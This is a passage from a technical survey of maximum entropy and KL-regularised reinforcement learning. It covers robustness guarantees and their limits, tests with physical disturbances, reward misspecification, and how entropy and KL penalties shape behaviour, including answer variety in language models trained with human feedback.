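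The adversary's budget also matters for changed dynamics. Suppose an episode lasts one step, each of two actions gives a reward of 1, and the next state is certain. For an agent that picks each action half the time, the formula gives a guaranteed return of exp(log 2) = 2, which is impossible because the return is always 1. Even leaving the dynamics unchanged uses log 2 of the adversary's budget, as it did for rewards. Subtracting this from the exponent gives the correct return of 1.

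Eysenbach and Levine also calculate the size of the budget. At each step, the worst-case adversary uses the policy's entropy plus the entropy of the altered transitions. With discrete states and actions, neither entropy can be negative, so the budget for an episode is at least the policy's total entropy. Intuitively, an agent that spreads its choices is harder to sabotage than one that always takes the same action, because the adversary must change many transitions in each state instead of one. By this reasoning, SAC's entropy target sets a minimum size for the robust set. This minimum is weak, however, because even unchanged dynamics use at least the logarithm of the number of actions per step, and policy entropy never exceeds that.

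The set of dynamics available to the adversary can also exclude simple changes. In one worked example, the next state has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary shifts the next state by β and raises the standard deviation to √2, for a penalty of about β²/2 + 5.65. Eysenbach and Levine note that the penalty would be infinite if the adversary shifted the state without changing the noise, so the set excludes that change.

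"Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems" acknowledges several other limits. The set of changes its guarantee covers differs from the sets engineers normally use, and maximum entropy training may not be robust over those. The guarantee for changed dynamics requires training on a pessimistic reward, which depends on how random the dynamics are. That is hard to estimate unless the randomness is the same everywhere. The guarantee also applies to a different reward from the one used in training, so someone who trains on r gets a guarantee for roughly the exponential of r.

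Ashlag and colleagues proved that adding an entropy bonus to the average reward cannot give the exact worst case over a set of changed dynamics for every possible reward. The same is true of any term that depends only on the policy and the original dynamics. In the proof, the reward is the same constant everywhere, so changing the dynamics does not affect the return, and the added term must be zero for every policy. An exact term would have to depend on the reward, because a changed transition does harm only if it leads somewhere worse.

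A lower bound can be valid without being exact. Suppose the agent in the one-step example takes one action with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.27. Both actions still give a reward of 1, so the true worst case is 1. The corrected bound gives exp(0.58 − 0.69) = 0.90, which is below the true worst case.

An entropy bonus can even make an agent's worst outcomes worse. Ashlag and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action and a gamble with almost the same average return but a small chance of a disastrous loss. An ordinary agent takes the safe action because its average return is slightly higher. An agent with an entropy bonus takes the gamble about half the time, because the bonus does not depend on risk. At any positive temperature, increasing the size of the loss can make this agent's average return over its worst outcomes arbitrarily low.

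### Tests with physical disturbances

Eysenbach and Levine trained agents in simulation and then changed the task. They used ordinary task rewards instead of the pessimistic version, so the results show how the usual algorithm behaves but do not directly test the dynamics theorem.

In one comparison on simulated robots with changed masses, the maximum entropy agent with a large temperature did at least as well as PR-MDP and NR-MDP, two methods designed for robustness that train against an adversary. The results were averaged over five training runs.

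In another test, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the experimenters then placed obstacles in the way. The SAC agent, trained with a temperature of 0.01, often went around them. An agent trained with the same code but a temperature of 0.00001, and so almost no entropy bonus, nearly always hit them. In a button-pressing task the higher temperature was 10, so what counts as a large temperature depends on the task and its rewards.

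The experimenters also displaced the puck in a random direction after 20 time steps. All the agents did well without the disturbance, whatever temperature they were trained at, but only the one trained at the highest temperature coped with large displacements.

In the hardest test, the agent had to insert a peg into a hole. For each trained policy, a search algorithm looked for the hole position where the policy performed worst. Both the ordinary and the maximum entropy agents succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved slightly. When it moved by 1.5 or 2 cm, only the maximum entropy agent succeeded, and beyond that both failed.

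Adding noise to an ordinary policy can also help an agent get past an obstacle, but the amount of noise is the same everywhere. In a navigation task with penalized areas near the start, the maximum entropy agent moved precisely at first and more randomly later. The ordinary agent with added noise could not get around a new obstacle without also straying into the penalized areas.

A final experiment compared SAC with ordinary training under changed rewards on four standard control tasks. Only SAC did well under the worst-case reward. But that reward was r − log π, so the test measured the objective SAC was trained to maximise, apart from the temperature.

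### One route or several

An agent can have high policy entropy and still follow a single route, wobbling a little to either side. A wall across that route will stop it. Ashlag and colleagues therefore studied state entropy, which measures how evenly the agent visits different states. A bonus for state entropy encourages the agent to use different routes.

In one experiment, agents trained on an empty grid and then faced added obstacles. When a large wall blocked part of the grid, agents with a state entropy bonus did much better than agents with only a policy entropy bonus or none. When seven small blocks were scattered at random, both kinds of entropy helped, policy entropy slightly more. When the goal moved, policy entropy helped and adding state entropy helped more. To make the comparison fair, each agent used the largest bonus that reduced performance on the original task by less than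 5%.

In the same paper's repeat of the puck-pushing test, policy entropy did much worse than state entropy. This is compatible with the 2021 result, because Eysenbach and Levine compared their agent only with one that had almost no entropy bonus, and policy entropy can be better than no entropy and still worse than state entropy. The tests also placed their three 3 cm blocks at different positions, though both put them about halfway between the puck and the goal. Eysenbach and Levine used SAC, while Ashlag and colleagues used PPO, whose standard versions add entropy only to the policy update, so their agent may not have planned for future entropy as SAC does.

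State entropy is harder to estimate than policy entropy, and with only four runs per estimate, its advantage was no longer clear. If the estimate uses a single run, the agent can score well by taking the same long, winding path every time instead of varying its route. Training with state entropy alone was also unstable, so the agents in the main tests also received a policy entropy bonus. Agents that later trained for another two million steps without that bonus kept nearly all their robustness.

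### Staying away from failure

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies whether entropy helps an agent stay safe when something disturbs its actions. Staying safe is a different kind of robustness from keeping the return high, since a robot may need to avoid falling even if that means less reward.

On a grid with a cliff, an agent that values future entropy tends to keep away from the edge, much as in the earlier example of the two rooms with buttons. In the open it has four safe moves, so its policy can have an entropy of up to log 4 ≈ 1.39. Next to the cliff only three moves are safe, and the maximum falls to log 3 ≈ 1.10. A higher temperature makes the agent keep further away.

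An agent usually learns about danger through a penalty for failure. Massiani and colleagues prove that, with a large enough penalty, the most probable action in each state is the same as if unsafe actions were forbidden. But the penalty has to grow with the temperature. If it stays fixed, the entropy bonus outweighs it at a high enough temperature, and the agent ignores the danger.

Massiani and colleagues tested resistance to noise on a simulated pendulum and a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They trained the agents without added noise. In the test, the agents always took their most probable action, and the researchers added random disturbances to it. Agents trained at higher temperatures withstood larger disturbances without failing. The pendulum stayed closer to upright instead of leaning towards its target, and the robot hopped more slowly. At high temperatures, some of the robots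 learned to stand still, which is very safe but does not do the task. Massiani and colleagues also prove that raising the temperature never lowers the total future entropy of the best safe policy. The evidence that this entropy makes agents resistant to noise comes only from the experiments.

### When the reward is wrong

The reward theorem also applies when the designer specifies the wrong reward. Let r be the reward used in training and r̃ the reward the designer wanted. For a single choice with α = 1, the agent's average reward under r̃ is at least the soft value minus the budget needed to include r̃ in the robust set. The table shows this bound for the agent trained on rewards of 2 and 1.

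| True rewards | Budget needed | Guaranteed average | Average the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.69 | 1.62 | 1.73 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| −10 and 1 | 12.00 | −9.69 | −7.04 |

If the designer has mixed up the two rewards, the guarantee is still useful. If the supposedly better action is actually harmful, the bound guarantees nothing better than a large loss, and the agent takes that action 73% of the time. Nothing in its training indicates that the reward is wrong. A very high temperature would only make its choices nearly random, with an average reward of about −4.5.

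The numerical size of an error in the reward can also be misleading. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* that many different rewards rank all policies in the same order. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, because the intermediate terms cancel. A robust set can therefore contain many rewards that differ numerically but lead to the same behaviour. Throughout training, their method re-estimates a single representative of the rewards equivalent to the original and trains the policy on that instead. It improved average returns on all eight tasks they tried.

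Liu and colleagues also trained simulated walking robots on rewards with random shifts, which could reward walking backwards, and then scored them on the original reward. On one two-legged robot, the entropy-based method's average return fell from about 2,860 without shifts to −260 with the largest shifts. Their improved version fell from about 3,390 to −190. It did slightly better, but with shifts this large neither agent learned the behavior that the original reward was meant to encourage.

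## Specifying behaviour with an entropy-regularised objective

Designers usually adjust a reward by trial and error until the agent does what they want. Levine calls this "as much art as science" and suggests that control as inference might make it more systematic, because in that framework a reward defines a probability distribution over behaviour. A designer could choose the distribution first and then work out the reward. This works if the designer can write the distribution down, which is rarely possible. Otherwise, the agent's behaviour also depends on the scale of the reward, the list of actions and how precisely each option must be carried out, and these can lead it away from the best outcome. Developers of language models face a similar problem when they penalise a model for departing from an earlier version of itself.

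### Turning a policy into a reward

In a fully observed task, where the agent sees everything relevant about the state, some deterministic policy always maximises ordinary reward. A reward that makes two actions exactly equal allows the agent to mix them, but it allows every possible mixture. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, show that the maximum entropy objective can single out one random policy. Take any policy π* that gives every action a positive probability, and set

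r(s, a) = α log π*(a|s).

The objective then equals −α times the KL divergence of π from π*, summed over the states the agent visits. Its maximum is zero, which the agent reaches only by following π*.

Suppose a designer wants a delivery robot to take one corridor 70% of the time and another 30%. The designer can set the reward to α log π*(a|s), where π* is the desired policy. At α = 1 the rewards are −0.36 and −1.20. A maximum entropy agent then splits its trips 70 to 30, while an ordinary agent always takes the first corridor. The method also works for long tasks, because the soft value of every state is α log Σₐ π*(a|s) = α log 1 = 0, so the dynamics do not affect the policy. An ordinary agent with the same reward would head for states where π* is nearly deterministic, since the most likely action there has a reward close to zero.

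Eysenbach and Levine use this reward to prove that any problem of maximising worst-case performance over a set of rewards has the same solution as some maximum entropy problem. They concede that the designer must solve the original problem first, because the reward contains its solution. The theorem therefore shows how much the framework can express, but does not make these problems easier to solve.

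The approach is more useful when the designer knows some other distribution that determines the right policy. In another of their examples, an agent keeps trying options until it finds the right one and cannot remember what it has tried. If the designer believes each option is right with probability p, the expected number of attempts is the sum of p/π over the options. The best policy is proportional to √p, and the reward that produces it at α = 1 is ½ log p. With beliefs of 90% and 10%, the agent tries the likelier option 75% of the time and needs 1.6 attempts on average. Choosing in proportion to the beliefs takes 2 attempts, and an agent that always tries the likelier option never finishes if that option is wrong. The randomness partly makes up for the lack of memory, since an agent that remembered its attempts would need only 1.1 on average.

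*MaD-RL* (2026) applies a related idea to language models whose answers should follow known frequencies. It counts how often each answer appears among the model's samples and computes the reward from the mismatch with the target frequencies.

### Scale, action lists and reference policies

When a designer writes the reward by hand, its scale is part of the specification. Doubling the earlier rewards of 2 and 1 raises the probability of the better action from 73% to 88% at α = 1. Few designers think of rewards as setting probabilities, but to make one action three times as probable as another, they must make its reward higher by α log 3.

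The list of actions also affects the probabilities. Suppose the worse action is listed twice, perhaps because two buttons do the same thing. The probability of the better action then falls to e²/(e² + 2e) = 58%, although the task hasn't changed.

| Times the worse action is listed | Probability of the better action | Soft value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.31 |
| 2 | 58% | 2.55 |
| 10 | 21% | 3.54 |

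Each redundant button raises a state's soft value, so in a longer task the agent would also take a detour to reach a state with such buttons.

*When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in flow-based generative models, which turn random noise into an output step by step. During reward training, their policy entropy stayed constant while the variety of their outputs collapsed. The entropy measured randomness in the generation steps, and that randomness no longer produced outputs that looked different.

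A reference policy π₀ removes the dependence on the list. The designer replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty of α KL(π‖π₀), and the best policy for a single choice becomes

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/α).

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a short proof that starts by splitting the penalty into an entropy bonus and an extra reward of α log π₀(a). In the example, a reference policy might give half its probability to the better action and half to the worse one. If the worse action appears twice, each copy gets a quarter. The better action keeps its probability of 73%, and the soft value stays at 1.62, however many copies there are.

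This works only if the designer recognises the copies. A reference policy that is uniform over all three entries gives 58% again. The designer still has to decide which options count as different and how probable each should be by default, but the reference policy makes that decision explicit.

The reference policy can also be too narrow. If it gives an action zero probability, the optimised policy must too, whatever the action's reward. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested reference policies for continuous control that all had the same average action in each state, which was good enough to reach 60% of the best performance. As the policies' spread around that average shrank towards zero, the KL penalty exploded and training became unstable.

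### When the best action must be precise

An entropy bonus discourages precision, even if the designer never meant it to. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) show this with a small task in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. The agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number leads to a bad one. The agent then picks again. In the good state, a number within 0.1 of zero earns 1 and any other number earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. The temperature is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99.

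| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if the agent acts well | 1 | −1 |
| Entropy available while acting well | log 0.2 = −1.61 | log 2 = 0.69 |
| Soft value after discounting | −0.60 | −0.30 |

The good state offers 2 more in reward but 2.30 less in entropy, so its soft value is lower. The maximum entropy optimum enters the bad state 57% of the time, even though an agent in the good state would almost never miss. SAC did worse, entering the bad state almost every time, because the single peak of its policy settled on the half that leads there. PPO learned to enter the good state. More training would not have helped SAC, because it had found roughly what its objective rewards.

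A uniform reference policy would not help either, since both states offer the same range of numbers. A reference policy concentrated near zero in the good state would help, but to specify that policy, the designer would already have to know the right action.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this can happen in any task with continuous actions. They insert an extra state between a chosen state and each of its successors. In the extra state, some actions lead to the original successor and the rest to a dead end. By adjusting the sizes of these two sets of actions and the reward at the dead end, they can give the extra states any soft values. They can therefore make the maximum entropy policy in the chosen state follow any distribution, while the best ordinary policy stays the same. If they do this everywhere, the maximum entropy optimum earns as little as the worst policy in the original task.

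The proof uses the log-policy formula, with Q set to α log π plus a constant. This formula allows a designer to specify any policy, but it also means that an unfavourable environment can lead to any policy. The extra states in the proof are constructed specifically to produce this result, so the theorem does not show how common such environments are.

Experiments with simulated vehicles suggest that the problem occurs in practice. In one task, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) had to follow a straight path. SAC learned quickly with a simplified model in which the agent controlled only thrust and pitch, but it always failed with a realistic model in which the agent set all four rotor speeds. PPO succeeded with the realistic model. SAC also did worse than PPO at steering a fast car and controlling a four-legged robot.

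SAC and PPO differ in many ways, so the comparison alone does not show that the entropy bonus caused SAC's failure. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second network on SAC's own data to estimate values without the bonus. At a critical moment in the quadrotor's flight, the soft values, which include the bonus, were highest for weak thrust that let the quadrotor fall, while the ordinary values were highest for actions that lifted it back towards the path. When they trained the policy on ordinary values wherever the two sets differed sharply, this mostly corrected its mistakes in both the quadrotor and car tasks, which is good evidence that the entropy bonus caused much of the failure.

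Lowering the temperature or, equivalently, scaling up the rewards reduces the problem but does not always remove it. In the small task, the good state has the higher soft value whenever α is below about 0.87, and at α = 0.2 the agent enters it more than 99.9% of the time. With a finite list of actions, the reward lost to the entropy bonus is at most α times the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of actions, so a low enough temperature makes the loss negligible. Continuous actions have no such limit, because entropy falls without bound as the required precision increases. Zhang and colleagues also show that for any fixed temperature, some choice of rewards recreates the problem. Their vehicle experiments already used α = 0.2. Tuning the temperature automatically helped in some of the difficult tasks, but SAC still performed worse than PPO.

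Lowering the temperature also removes some of the benefits of entropy. SAC beat PPO on three other tasks in the same study. In one, PPO got stuck in front of a wall because moving straight towards the goal earned immediate reward, while SAC found the way around. As the temperature falls, the policy also becomes nearly deterministic, so the designer loses control over how often the agent takes each good option.

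### The pretrained language model as a reference policy

A pretrained language model already provides a detailed reference policy. It has learned to predict large amounts of human text, and it assigns a probability to every possible text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. They then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for diverging from the pretrained model.

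Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this amounts to Bayesian updating. They treat a whole text x as a single choice, so the best policy is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/α)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The pretrained model π₀ is the prior, and exp(r/α) plays the part of the evidence, as it does for the optimality variable. The training objective equals α log Z minus α KL(π‖π*), so maximising it brings the model as close as possible to the posterior.

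Suppose the pretrained model gives two answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the rarer answer's reward is higher by 1. The update raises the rarer answer's probability to 23% at α = 1 and to 99.96% at α = 0.1. Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the texts with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly.

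The risk-seeking that affects inference with random dynamics does not arise here, because adding a token has a deterministic result. It can arise when the model interacts with a user or a search engine, because the model does not control the replies.

Whether collapse is a fault depends on the use. Someone who wants a single translation may be happy with the best one every time, and someone who wants ten different stories could include variety in the reward. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge the first case but reply that a full distribution also lets developers measure how uncertain the model is.

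They also argue that the KL term, rather than reward maximisation, explains why the method works. Training on reward without the KL term degenerates, and a method that fits a similar target without reinforcement learning gets comparable results. But the explicit penalty may matter less than this suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes evidence that the penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early. At the same distance from the pretrained model, the penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true reward.

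The Bayesian view separates choosing a target from reaching it, and either step can fail. Any error in the reward model carries over to the target, and the exponential magnifies it. At a temperature of α = 0.1, a text whose reward is too high by 1 becomes about 22,000 times more probable relative to the others. Korbak and colleagues note that people who compared texts in two earlier studies agreed only about 70% of the time, so it is unclear what a correct reward would be. They add that their view gives little guidance on setting the temperature.

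The target also inherits the pretrained model's biases. If two answers have the same reward, their relative probabilities stay as they were in the pretrained model, whatever the temperature. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that common settings often put most of the target's probability on one kind of answer. At α = 0.001, which the paper gives as an example of a low setting, a reward difference of 0.005 makes one answer about 150 times more probable than another that was equally probable in the pretrained model.

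To fix this, they raise the reward of good answers that the pretrained model rarely gives. If two correct answers start with probabilities of 90% and 10%, adding α log 9 to the reward of the rarer one makes them equally probable. This is the log-policy reward adapted to a reference policy, r = α log(π*/π₀). This method improved variety without lowering quality in language models and in models that design molecules.

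### Whether training reaches the target

With automatically checked answers, the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without a penalty, every distribution over correct answers is equally good, but training does not preserve all the correct answers. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model with several equally good answers, two common training methods eventually settle on a single one. Answers that the model samples more often receive more reinforcement, so small early differences in probability grow.

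With the penalty, the target is much better. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that it approaches the pretrained model conditioned on being correct as the temperature falls. If the pretrained model gives the only three correct answers probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, their probabilities under the target approach 20%, 44% and 36%.

On each training problem, a model that matched this target would be more likely to succeed than the pretrained model, whether it had one attempt or a hundred. Yet *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that during this kind of training, single-attempt accuracy rises but success over many attempts often falls. Dymetman notes that success over many attempts sometimes falls below the pretrained model's level. A narrow target cannot explain that drop on the training problems. Either the trained model has not matched the target or,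 as in some recent work, the developers have removed the penalty.

According to Dymetman, this happens because a real model can't match the target exactly, and a low temperature makes variety almost worthless compared with correctness. In the example with three correct answers, one imperfect model might be correct 93% of the time and keep nearly the right balance between the answers, while another is correct 98% of the time but gives the third answer in 88% of cases. The second model scores higher on the training objective when α is below about 0.064. More generally, a model that drops one of two equally probable correct answers loses only α log 2 on the objective. At α = 0.001 that is 0.0007, less than it would gain from being correct 0.1 percentage points more often.

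Several papers attribute the loss of variety in a model's answers to the direction of the KL divergence. The training objective averages over the model's own outputs, so it penalises the model heavily for giving answers the target excludes but only mildly for dropping answers the target allows. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes this argument, and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) adds that the effect grows as the temperature falls, even if the target is diverse. GX-Chen and colleagues object that reversing the divergence in the penalty also changes the target, and the new target may be just as narrow. Dymetman's suggestion avoids this objection because it keeps the conditioned model as the target and reverses only the divergence used to measure distance from it. The reversed divergence becomes infinite if the model drops a correct answer completely.

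A stronger KL penalty can preserve variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty helps when the pretrained model is already capable but can hold back learning when the model is weak. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes penalising only changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers, so the model can still reduce the probability of wrong ones. On several mathematics datasets, this gave better results than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength.

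The same idea can apply to opinions, where no single answer is correct. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) splits the distance from the usual target into two parts, one for how often the model expresses each perspective and one for how it words its responses within a perspective. A designer can therefore set each perspective's share directly and let the reward and the pretrained model determine the wording.
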